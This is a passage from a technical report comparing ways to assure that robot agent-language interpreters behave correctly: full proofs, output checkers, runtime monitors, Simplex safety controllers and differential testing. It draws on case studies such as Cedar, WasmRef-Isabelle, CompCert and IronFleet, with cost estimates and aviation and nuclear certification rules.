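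For one pair of programs exchanging goals, monitoring added about 5 to 8 milliseconds per action. That made the very short actions in the benchmark several times slower, but the delay would hardly matter for a drive that takes several seconds. The benchmark's oracle approved everything without evaluating any rules, so real rules would add some time.

A monitor can also make mistakes when messages from different components arrive out of order. Suppose a sensor reports that bay 1 is occupied just before the interpreter sends the drive command, but the command reaches the monitor first. The monitor would let the robot drive. Ghaffari Saadat and colleagues keep a queue for each stream of messages, and the monitor releases the earliest message once every queue contains one. They proved that this restores the original order as long as each stream is itself in order. But a component that sends nothing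 can then hold up all the others, and the system can deadlock if the monitor holds back a message that another component needs before it can send its own.

Perez, Mavridou and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring ROS2*, warn that errors in the monitoring software can threaten a whole mission. Their tools reduce the amount of hand-written code by translating engineers' requirements, written in a restricted form of English, into temporal logic and then into monitors in C.

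### What should happen after an alarm

If a monitor blocks a robot's progress reports, the robot keeps driving, and the program that sent it can no longer follow its progress. Paltrinieri and Ferrando's monitor therefore responds differently depending on whether the robot has accepted the goal. Before the robot accepts, the monitor can reject the goal, but it has to send a proper rejection to the requesting program, which would otherwise wait for an answer. After the robot accepts, the monitor has to ask it to cancel, and the robot may already be moving.

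The vGOAL interpreter halts when its SAT check fails. Whether halting is safe depends on the machine. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes two systems that each run a pair of programs and compare their outputs. When the programs controlling railway signals around Gothenburg disagree, the signals turn red and trains stop. When the programs controlling the flaps and slats of an Airbus A310 disagree, the system disconnects after a short delay, which is acceptable only because backup procedures exist for flying and landing without the system.

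### The Simplex architecture

In the Simplex architecture, a simple, trusted safety controller takes over when the main controller is about to do something dangerous. For a delivery robot, the main controller could be an agent program and its unverified interpreter. A decision module examines each command and decides whether to switch to the safety controller. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which prevents aircraft from flying into the ground. Its safety controller rolls the aircraft and pulls up.

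The decision module has to act while the safety controller can still prevent an accident. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state recoverable if the safety controller, starting from there, can keep the system in recoverable states from then on. Suppose the delivery robot's safety controller simply brakes. With speed v, braking deceleration a and distance d to a parked vehicle, the robot can stop in time if

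$$d \;\geq\; \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At a top speed of 2 metres per second and a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared, the robot needs 2 metres to stop. If the decision module runs every tenth of a second, the robot can travel another 0.2 metres before the next decision, so the module must brake whenever the distance to the vehicle is below 2.2 metres. A monitor that raised the alarm at half a metre would correctly detect the danger, but the robot would still hit the vehicle at about 1.7 metres per second.

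This guarantee holds only if the robot starts in a recoverable state, the decision module and safety controller are correct, and the measurements and model of the robot are accurate. For example, if a wet floor halves the deceleration, the robot needs 4 metres to stop. The decision module and safety controller must also run in every control cycle. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that an operating-system fault that crashes either one removes the guarantee. *S3A* (2012) describes one remedy, which is to run them on separate hardware from the main controller.

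In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the decision module waits until the safety controller has stabilised the system before it returns control to the main controller.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) removes the need to trust the safety controller. The decision module receives a sequence of commands, such as "drive for another tenth of a second, then brake to a halt". It accepts the sequence only if following it is permanently safe, and otherwise continues with the last sequence it accepted. The paper proves that the system stays safe whatever the two controllers propose, provided the decision module is correct and the system starts with a safe sequence. The module is thus an output checker that tests for safety instead of agreement with the semantics. A checker that rejects everything is safe but useless,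 so a second theorem gives conditions under which the main controller stays in charge.

With Simplex, the robot can avoid collisions even if the interpreter is incorrect, but it still needs a correct interpreter to do its job. For example, a robot that took every parcel to the wrong empty bay would never trigger the safety controller.

### Comparing Cedar's production code with a Lean model

Differential testing runs two implementations on the same inputs and compares their results to look for wrong decisions as well as dangerous ones. If one implementation is an executable version of the semantics, a difference suggests a mistake in the other, though the semantics may allow both results or contain an error.

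Amazon uses this method for Cedar, a language for writing policies on who may do what in an application. In a task-list application, one policy might permit users to do anything with their own lists, and another might forbid interns from creating lists. Cedar allows a request if at least one "permit" policy applies and no "forbid" policy does. Deriving such a permission is similar to deriving `may_move(bay1)`, so Cedar is a useful comparison for agent languages.

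Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024), in *How We Built Cedar*, describe two implementations: a short model in Lean and faster production code in Rust. These are their sizes in lines:

| Component | Lean model | Lean proofs | Rust production code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets and maps | 244 | 681 | – |
| Policy evaluation and authorisation | 897 | 347 | 4,877 |
| Validator, which checks policies for type errors | 532 | 4,686 | 6,702 |
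| Parser | – | – | 4,114 |

Proofs about the Lean model show, for instance, that a "forbid" policy always overrides a "permit" policy, and that a policy the validator accepts never causes a type error. The proofs do not cover the Rust code, and the evidence that it behaves like the model comes from millions of random tests.

Random inputs are useful only if they reach the important code. Policies and data generated separately would mostly refer to things that don't exist, so the tests would mainly exercise error handling. The Cedar team therefore generates a description of the data first, then matching data, and then policies and requests that use it. Even so, about a third of the conditions from one generator were just "true" or "false", until the team added another generator that reduced the share to about a tenth.

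Work on the proofs revealed 4 bugs, and random testing revealed another 21. Only 10 of those 21 came from comparing the Lean model with the Rust code. The others came from testing properties of the Rust code directly, for example that printing a policy and parsing it again gives the same policy. The comparison also revealed mistakes in the model, which at one point rejected a valid form of internet address. The two implementations also measured the length of text differently, and the team eventually dropped the length feature because it confused users.

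Each test runs for six hours a day on four virtual processors, so the eight tests the paper lists use 192 processor-hours a day for each supported version of Cedar. The Lean model is fast enough for this testing, with a median time of 6 microseconds for an authorisation, compared with 10 for the Rust code.

Testing still missed some bugs. The Rust code's `in` operation, which tests whether something belongs to a group, had an error that no generated input exposed. The generators also missed an input on which the validator ran forever, a bug the team found while trying to prove that the validator always finishes.

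In 2024, Disselkoen and colleagues considered proving the production code correct instead. They decided against deploying code generated from Lean because few developers know Lean and it lacks many useful libraries. They also judged that the tools for verifying Rust could not yet handle enough of the language. Language models have since made proofs much less work to write, but this does not give Lean the libraries it lacked.

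### WasmRef-Isabelle as a reference for fuzzing

The developers of Wasmtime, a program that runs WebAssembly, use WasmRef-Isabelle in a similar way. They generate random WebAssembly programs, a technique called fuzzing, and compare Wasmtime's results with the verified interpreter's. The official reference interpreter was too slow because the time it took grew with the square of the program's running time. *WasmRef-Isabelle* (Trela, 2024) reports 1.90 million tests with the official interpreter, 2.74 million with the verified one, and 2.79 million with an unverified interpreter built for speed. Using the verified interpreter instead of the fast unverified one therefore reduced the number of tests by only about 2%.

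Trela does not report how many bugs the comparison found in Wasmtime. The proof does not rule out crashes in the verified interpreter, and a test that crashes it gives no result to compare. But the proof does show that the interpreter's answers agree with the formal specification. This is a stronger guarantee than Cedar's Lean model offers, because that model is itself the specification and its proofs cover only selected properties.

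A reference implementation also has to be updated as the language changes. WasmRef-Isabelle covers version 1.0 of WebAssembly and one extension. According to *Updating WasmCert-Isabelle to WebAssembly 2.0*, moving the underlying formalisation to version 2.0 required changing most of it, including the proofs.

Even extensive fuzzing leaves bugs behind. The Bytecode Alliance's *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026) reports that Wasmtime's developers found a significant set of vulnerabilities in three weeks with new tools based on language models. Comparing results may never have been able to reveal some of these flaws, so they do not measure how well the verified reference works.

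### What an agent language would need

No published work appears to test an agent interpreter against an executable semantics in this way. Some of the parts for such a test exist, such as the bigraph encoding of CAN, which already runs. A reference implementation of vGOAL's minimal-model calculation could simply apply rules until they derive nothing new.

Like an output checker, the test must accept any move the semantics permits. The reference should therefore return every permitted move, and the test should continue from the one the production interpreter chose. To do this, the test needs access to the interpreter's beliefs, goals and unfinished plans, and a rule for when a cycle ends. Exposing the Location5 disagreement would also require robots that finish moving at different times.

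The inputs must include changes over several cycles, because a test of one cycle would never expose the interpreter that keeps old permissions. Suppose a generator uses separate coin tosses in each cycle to decide whether the robot has a parcel and whether bay 1 is free. A test of two cycles exposes the bug if both facts are true in the first cycle and at least one is false in the second, which has a probability of ¼ × ¾, or about 19%. Twenty such tests would all miss the bug less than 2% of the time.

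Other bugs depend on the form of the rules. A generator that never repeats a condition within a rule would not expose the interpreter that fails on `holding and holding → may_signal`. To find the fault involving the closed warehouse door, the generator would have to produce circular rules and then remove the outside fact that supports them.

### Do separately written programs fail independently?

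Differential testing misses any mistake that both implementations make in the same way. Shared mistakes are also a problem in N-version programming, where several teams write the same program and the system takes a majority vote. Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently.

Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all of them on a million more and compared the results with those of a carefully tested reference program. If version i fails with probability pᵢ and failures are independent, the probability that two or more versions fail on the same test is

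$$P_{\text{more}} = 1 - \prod_i (1-p_i) - \sum_i p_i \prod_{j\neq i}(1-p_j)$$

The last two terms are the probabilities that no version fails and that exactly one does. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that, by this formula, two or more versions should have failed on about 127 of the million tests. The actual number was 1,255, even though every version was right on more than 99% of the tests.

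Students who work independently can still write versions that fail on the same inputs. Suppose 1% of inputs are difficult, and each version fails only on a random tenth of those. Each version then fails on one input in 1,000. If the failures were statistically independent, two versions would fail together on about one input in a million, but these two fail together on about one in 10,000. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. Several students, for instance, overlooked one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line.

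The experiment covered one problem and programs of at most about 1,000 lines, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. It also counted two versions as failing together even if they gave different wrong answers, although comparing their outputs would reveal the disagreement. So the excess does not directly measure how many errors differential testing would miss. It is still a good reason not to treat agreement between two programs as proof that both are right.

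Programs written by AI show the same pattern. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) reports a repeat of the experiment with 48 programs from AI coding agents. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected. Many programs contained the same geometrical mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. Voting among three versions nevertheless reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

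*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 problems. Voting among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and less than 30% when the same model wrote all the programs. Having one model write both an agent interpreter and its reference would therefore be a poor way to get independent implementations. A proof that the reference follows the semantics helps more, because a mistake can then escape the comparison only if it is in the semantics or in something else the proof assumes to be correct.

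### Checking language-model agents in Lean

Some recent work applies formal checking to agents based on language models. These agents often follow a workflow, a graph of steps with written instructions for the model. *Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) checks these workflows and recordings of their runs at three levels.

At the first level, Lean checks the structure of the graph, for example that every step can be reached and that no step reads a variable before another has produced it. At the second level, each step has preconditions and postconditions, and Lean checks that earlier steps establish whatever later ones need. This check found a workflow in which a step that verified a software fix needed evidence from an earlier step but had no access to the conversation that contained it.

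The second level rests on an assumption about the language model. If Π is the information available before step s, the assumption is

$$\Pi \models \text{pre}(s) \;\Longrightarrow\; \exists\,\Pi' = \text{LLM}(s,\Pi)\;\text{ such that }\;\Pi' \models \text{post}(s)$$

In words, if a step's preconditions hold, the model can produce a result that satisfies the step's postconditions. Lean does not prove this, and the model may still fail to do so on a particular run. A language model also writes the conditions from the instructions. Wang and colleagues reviewed 1,460 of these conditions by hand and found 36 that were wrong, although correcting them did not change whether any workflow passed.

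The third level checks whether each step in a recorded run did what it should have. Lean can evaluate precise conditions, such as whether a result has the required format. Python programs test others, and another language model judges conditions stated only in natural language. A run that passes all these checks has therefore not necessarily been formally proved correct.

On a set of difficult programming tasks, workflows that passed the second level solved 58% on average, compared with 43% for those that failed it. Each group had only three workflows, so other differences between the groups could explain part of the gap.

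Lean4Agent is closer to verifying an agent program than to verifying an interpreter. No level of the framework proves that AgentSPEX, the software that runs the workflows, follows the graph Lean has checked. If AgentSPEX gave a step the wrong variables, the proof about the workflow would still be valid, but the run would not match it.

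## What each method leaves to trust, and how the costs compare

The trusted base of a guarantee is everything that must be right for the guarantee to hold but that the guarantee does not cover. For a Lean4Agent proof, it includes the AgentSPEX software, which is unproved. Rushby introduced the idea in 1981 for computer security. The survey *QED at Large* (2020) uses Kumar's division of the trusted base into formal models, components that have no formal model (such as an operating system), and the tools that check proofs. A full proof of an agent interpreter and a verified output checker both rely on all three. With the output checker, the trusted base also includes every part of the interpreter that the checker doesn't check.

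### The trusted base of a full proof

If the semantics in the proof assistant is wrong, the proof can still succeed, and the interpreter will be wrong in the same way. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) describes such a case in a version of CompCert for the KVX processor. Its definition of the machine code gave 0 as the result of a certain kind of load from an invalid address, as the processor's manual does. But CompCert treats every address outside a program's own blocks of memory as invalid, whereas the processor allows access to the whole page around a block. The real load could therefore return a different value, even though all the proofs succeeded.

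The proof kernel can also have bugs, and researchers have found about one critical bug a year in Coq's. Monniaux and Boulmé consider it highly unlikely that anyone would accidentally trigger one in a way that let a wrong optimisation past both inspection and testing. Their argument assumes that the people writing proofs are not trying to exploit the kernel. An AI prover that keeps whatever the kernel accepts might trigger such a bug by chance, so it is worth checking its output with a second, independent proof checker, which Coq and Isabelle both support.

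Code generation must also be trusted. Monniaux and Boulmé know of no bug in Coq's export tool that could make CompCert produce wrong code, but few other large projects have tested the tool. Errors are more likely where the exported code interacts with ordinary code. In Coq, as in mathematics, a function always returns the same value for the same input. Monniaux and Boulmé link Coq code to an outside function that counts its own calls and so returns a new number each time. It can be proved in Coq that two calls give equal results, but the results differ when the program runs.

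An agent interpreter could have this problem with the selection function that the programmer supplies. Suppose the function picks a free bay at random, and the interpreter calls it once to reserve a bay and again to send the drive command. The robot may then reserve bay 1 and drive to bay 2, even though the proof rules this out.

The compiler and linker then turn the exported code into machine code. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the kernel's users no longer have to trust either of them on some processors, because an automatic tool checks their output against the verified C code. Heiser preferred this to compiling seL4 with CompCert, because the seL4 and CompCert proofs use different logics and nobody could be certain that they made the same assumptions about C. Joining a verified agent interpreter to a verified compiler would raise the same difficulty, since the two proofs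 can be combined only if they make the same assumptions about the language of the exported code.

The seL4 proof assumes that the processor works as its formal model describes, and that about 340 lines of assembly code and 1,200 lines of startup code are correct. *Granite* (2026) extends verification below machine code, to the design of a processor. It still relies on an instruction-set specification of about 700 lines, models of the memory and the outside world, the Rocq kernel, and a program that prints the circuit in a hardware language. A matching proof about the software would remove the need to trust the instruction-set specification.

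The last item is the interface to the sensors and motors. Some devices, such as cameras, can write to memory without going through the processor, and the seL4 proof has to assume that they don't overwrite the kernel. A faulty camera driver on the delivery robot could likewise overwrite the array that stores the robot's beliefs, and the interpreter would then run correctly but use false beliefs.

### The trusted base of an output check

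An output checker needs a correctness condition, which for vGOAL's minimal models could be the three tests on numbered atoms. Someone also has to encode the program and the result in a form the checker can read, and the checker has to be correct. The interpreter's other stages remain in the trusted base. For vGOAL's built-in check, these include messages, updates to beliefs and goals, the removal of variables, and the loop that waits for robots.

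| Item | Full proof | Verified checker | Unverified check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantics or correctness condition | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted |
| Proof kernel | Trusted | Trusted | Not needed |
| Interpreter code for the checked stages | Proved | Need not be right | Trusted wherever the check misses errors |
| Interpreter code for the other stages | Proved | Trusted | Trusted |
| Encoding of the program and result | Not needed | Proved, if the checker reads the original program | Trusted |
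| Checker, and any solver it relies on | Not needed | Proved | Trusted |
| Code export, compiler and hardware | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted |
| Sensors and motors | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted |

A verified checker leaves less to trust than an unverified check that covers the same stages. A wrong result can pass the verified checker only if there is a fault in something the full proof also relies on, such as the correctness condition or the compiler. An unverified check also lets a wrong result through whenever the interpreter and the check fail together. With the algorithm printed for vGOAL, this would happen with a stale permission in the one-bay program.

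An unverified check can let through fewer errors than a verified one if it covers more of the interpreter's cycle. Suppose, for illustration, that an interpreter makes a wrong decision once in 100,000 decisions, and that half of its errors arise while it computes minimal models. A verified checker for minimal models stops that half, so a wrong decision reaches the robot once in 200,000. An unverified check of the whole cycle that misses one error in ten lets through one in a million. vGOAL's Location5 fault was in an unchecked stage, so coverage matters at least as much as a proof of the checker.

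The remaining methods require the engineer to trust more of the interpreter. Model checking through an interpreter tests its code for one agent program, but the engineer has to trust the model of the environment, the model checker and the choice of variables the checker may ignore. With a monitor, the engineer has to trust the safety rule, the monitor's sensors and the mechanism that stops the robot, and has no assurance that the decisions follow the agent program. After differential testing, the engineer still has to trust the interpreter on every untested input.

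### Where verified compilers fail

Two studies looked for bugs in verified systems and recorded where they found them. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) presents Csmith, which generates random C programs for differential testing of compilers. Csmith has to avoid 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, because C leaves the meaning of programs that contain them open and two correct compilers could disagree.

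Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid program and silently produced wrong code for another. The table sorts the bugs by part of the compiler. The front end reads the C program, the middle end optimises it and the back end produces machine code.

| Compiler | Front end | Middle end | Back end | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCC | 0 | 49 | 17 | 13 |
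| LLVM | 10 | 75 | 74 | 43 |
| CompCert, not counting a handful of crashes | 6 | 0 | 2 | – |

CompCert's six front-end bugs were in code that its proof did not cover. In one, the compiler treated a signed comparison as unsigned, so a function returned 0 where C requires 1. The two back-end bugs occurred because the definition of PowerPC machine code set no limit on the size of a certain number, so CompCert produced instructions with numbers too large to fit, and the assembler rejected them.

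Csmith found no bugs in CompCert's middle end, which is strong evidence in favour of proof because Csmith's designers aimed it at that part of a compiler. By early 2011 they had tested CompCert for about six years of processor time, and Csmith could no longer find wrong-code errors in the version then under development. By then, CompCert's main developer had extended the proof to cover more of the front end, partly in response to their bug reports.

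Later bugs appeared in similar places. Monniaux and Boulmé list cases in which the verified part of CompCert chose the right instruction and unverified code printed a different one. In one, the arguments of a multiply-and-add instruction came out in the wrong order. The KVX version printed "and" for "nand". An agent interpreter has a similar last step that turns `may_move(bay1)` into a motor command. A proof that ends at `may_move(bay1)` does not rule out this step sending the wrong bay number.

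Although Knight and Leveson had found many shared failures among separately written programs, Yang and colleagues had never seen two unrelated compilers give the same wrong output for a test. Their explanation is that most compiler bugs are in code that works on the compiler's internal form of the program, and these forms differ widely between compilers. This is encouraging for unverified checks, because a check using a different method from the interpreter's may catch more errors than a second copy of the same algorithm would.

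### Where verified distributed systems fail

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs found through code review and testing in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. These research systems keep copies of data on several servers, and the protocols that keep the copies consistent have machine-checked proofs.

| Where the bugs lay | Number | Example |
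|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network, disk and operating system | 11 | A server crashed when a request arrived in pieces |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool reported success after the prover had crashed |
| Specifications | 2 | A server could carry out the same request twice and still pass |
| Verified protocols | 0 | – |

They spent more than eight months looking for errors in the protocols and found none. In a year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems, they counted 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. The two counts can't be compared directly, because the unverified systems are far larger and have many more users.

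Nine of the 11 bugs in the connecting code made servers crash or hang, which a safety proof does not rule out. One was a stack overflow in code that Coq had generated from a verified function. It happened when one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind another. The proof covered the function's result but not the memory it used, much as in Mendez and Kampik's list-length example.

In another bug, Chapar's servers accepted duplicate network packets and applied them again, so an old update could overwrite a newer one. The delivery robot could fail in a similar way. Suppose its sensing component receives "bay 1 is free", then "bay 1 is occupied", then a delayed copy of the first message. The component restores `free(bay1)`, and a fully proved interpreter correctly grants permission to enter an occupied bay. An output checker would approve the decision, because it takes its beliefs from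 the same component.

The specification bug in the table led to a disagreement. Fonseca and colleagues disabled IronFleet's protection against repeated requests by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that their definition of correctness had never included that protection, and they added a comment to the code saying so.

The code that connects verified and unverified parts is usually a few hundred lines long, so testing it thoroughly is feasible. Fonseca and colleagues built tools that automatically detect 13 of the 16 bugs, for example by duplicating packets and making disk operations fail. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had no bugs in its connecting code.

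Developers can also extend a proof to cover a part that was previously unverified. An unverified part of CompCert that handles copying blocks of memory once produced wrong code on four kinds of processor. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (Berard and Kreckel, 2026) describes a replacement built for the software that shuts down nuclear reactors. A proved step now breaks each copy into pieces that match single hardware operations, so only a simple one-to-one translation remains unproved. With this and related changes, the functions that bring in input signals ran 1.9 times as fast on average. Framatome, the company that makes the system, has not yet put the new version into its product.

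### A simple cost comparison

A full proof has a cost P at the start and a cost m each time the code changes. A checker costs K to build and verify, and it then adds a cost to every decision. If U is the number of changes and N is the number of decisions that all the robots make, then

$$\text{full proof} = P + mU \qquad\qquad \text{checker} = K + N\,(r + qa)$$

Here r is the cost of the time one check takes, q is the chance that the checker rejects a correct decision, and a is the cost of dealing with such a false alarm.

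A change that makes the interpreter faster without changing the language requires no work on the checker, but a change to the language's rules requires a new version of the checker. The example below assumes that every change is to the rules and adds k for each, so the checker's total becomes K + kU + N(r + qa).

All the numbers are illustrative. Suppose a first proof costs $600,000, within the range estimated earlier, and each update costs $10,000, or about two weeks of work. The checker costs $60,000 to build and $2,000 to update. Each check delays the robot by 0.06 seconds, the largest delay measured for vGOAL's SAT check. If a robot's time is worth $6 an hour, that delay costs $0.0001. One correct decision in a million sets off a false alarm, and restarting the robot costs $100, which adds another $0.0001 per decision. For a robot that makes 1.5 million decisions a year, checking then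 costs $1,500 over five years.

AI-written proofs could reduce all four development costs. The assumed costs in the rows for AI-written proofs are $120,000 for the first proof, $1,000 for each proof update, $20,000 for the checker and $500 for each checker update. The first proof stays fairly expensive because people still have to write and review the semantics.

| Case, over five years | Full proof | Checker | Fleet size at which costs are equal |
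|---|---|---|---|
| Language changes monthly, 20 robots | $1,200,000 | $210,000 | 680 robots |
| Language changes yearly, 2,000 robots | $650,000 | $3,070,000 | about 390 robots |
| Monthly changes, 20 robots, AI-written proofs | $180,000 | $80,000 | about 90 robots |
| Yearly changes, 2,000 robots, AI-written proofs | $125,000 | $3,022,500 | about 70 robots |

With these numbers, the checker is cheaper for the small fleet with a changing language, and the full proof is cheaper for the large fleet with a stable one. AI-written proofs make both methods cheaper, but they save more money on the full proof because there is more to prove, so the break-even point moves to a much smaller fleet. They don't reduce the time robots spend waiting for checks.

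The result for the large fleet could easily change, because almost all of the checker's $3 million comes from the assumed delay and false alarms, and good design could remove most of both. The numbered check should take far less than 0.06 seconds. A checker proven to accept every correct result, like Abdulaziz and Lammich's plan validator, would raise no false alarms unless something in its trusted base failed. If r and q are both close to zero, the checker for the large fleet costs about $70,000 in the older case and $22,500 with AI-written proofs, and is cheaper than the full proof for any number of robots.

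The formula omits two costs of using a checker instead of a proof. First, an unproved interpreter sometimes makes real mistakes, and each one the checker catches also stops a robot. One mistake in ten million decisions would stop robots in the large fleet 1,500 times over five years, at a cost of $150,000. Second, the robots would act on any mistake in a stage the checker does not cover, and one serious accident could cost more than everything in the table. Comparing prices is therefore fair only if the checker covers nearly as much of the interpreter as the proof does.

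### What assessors accept in aviation

Aircraft software usually has to meet the objectives in DO-178C. Two companion documents from 2011 are relevant to proofs and checks. DO-333 covers formal methods, and DO-330 covers tool qualification, the approval of software tools. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recognises both in *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), and its European counterpart, EASA, does the same in *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*.

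NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* explains that DO-333 now lets applicants use formal methods, including proofs, as evidence without first justifying them as an alternative to the usual methods. This evidence can also concern the final machine code, but the applicant must then meet a further objective about the verification itself, according to the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1037 Formal Methods Objectives for Executable Object Code* (2020), an informational paper without official force. The FAA does not let applicants use DO-333 on its own, so a proof of an agent interpreter would count towards only some of DO-178C's objectives.

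DO-330 covers the tools that developers use to produce or verify the software. Pothon (2015), in *Dissimilar tools*, explains that a tool needs no qualification if someone verifies its output. Output checking relies on the same principle, but here the check happens before the aircraft flies. In the NASA study, between 2014 and 2016, the avionics company Rockwell Collins and the University of Iowa extended this principle using Kind 2, a model checker that can write a certificate containing a proof of its answer. They investigated whether a developer could qualify the small program that checks the certificate instead of qualifying the model checker itself.

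A checking tool normally earns credit only for what it checks. AdaCore, which makes tools for safety-critical software, gives the example of a program that tests whether source code follows a coding standard. That program earns credit only for the objective about that standard. By the same reasoning, a checker for minimal models would earn no credit for how an interpreter updates beliefs.

Neither document gives credit for an output check merely because it runs during flight. The check is part of the aircraft's software, so it needs its own evidence under DO-178C. It might still reduce the level of assurance required, since that level depends on how severe a failure would be. A developer could argue that the check turns a dangerous action into a safe stop, but the argument has to cover the whole system, including whether stopping is safe in the air.

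These rules also affect the cost comparison. When a developer modifies approved software, the FAA asks for an analysis of what the change affects and what needs verifying again. An improvement to the interpreter adds no cost in the formula because the checker stays the same, but it would still require this analysis.

### Nuclear reactors and autonomous systems

Assessors apply especially strict standards to reactor protection software. Engineers draw a diagram of connected function blocks, such as adders and switches, and a generator turns the diagram into C. The standard IEC 60880 requires protection against errors that translation tools might introduce. Berard and Kreckel describe a broad consensus that developers should both verify each tool's output by diverse means and give convincing evidence that the tool preserves the meaning of its input.

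Framatome's tools do this in two stages. First, a separate program compares the generated C with the diagram, block by block and connection by connection. It also checks that every block runs before the blocks that use its result, and accepts any order that meets this condition. The program shares no source code with the generator, so that one hidden fault cannot affect both. Then the verified compiler CompCert compiles the C.

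The assessors in this case give weight to both a proof and an output check, but all the checking happens before the software reaches the reactor. Neither replaces full testing of the finished system. Berard and Kreckel expect the main benefit to come later, when engineers need to justify small changes to a diagram.

Autonomous systems raise a further problem because most existing standards barely cover autonomy or uncertainty. *Towards a framework for certification of reliable autonomous systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) proposes dividing such a system into three layers and working out how to certify each. The framework is a roadmap for regulators, engineers and researchers rather than a standard, so developers cannot claim credit under it for a proof or a run-time check.

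Fisher and colleagues point out that assessors sometimes need to know both what a system did and why. A car may break the speed limit because it has a false belief about the limit, or because it has concluded that speeding is the only way to avoid a crash. A monitor that measures only the car's speed cannot distinguish the two. An agent interpreter can record the beliefs and rules behind each decision, but the record is useful as evidence only if the interpreter followed them. Either a full proof or an output check can establish this, and with an output check the witness can serve as the record.
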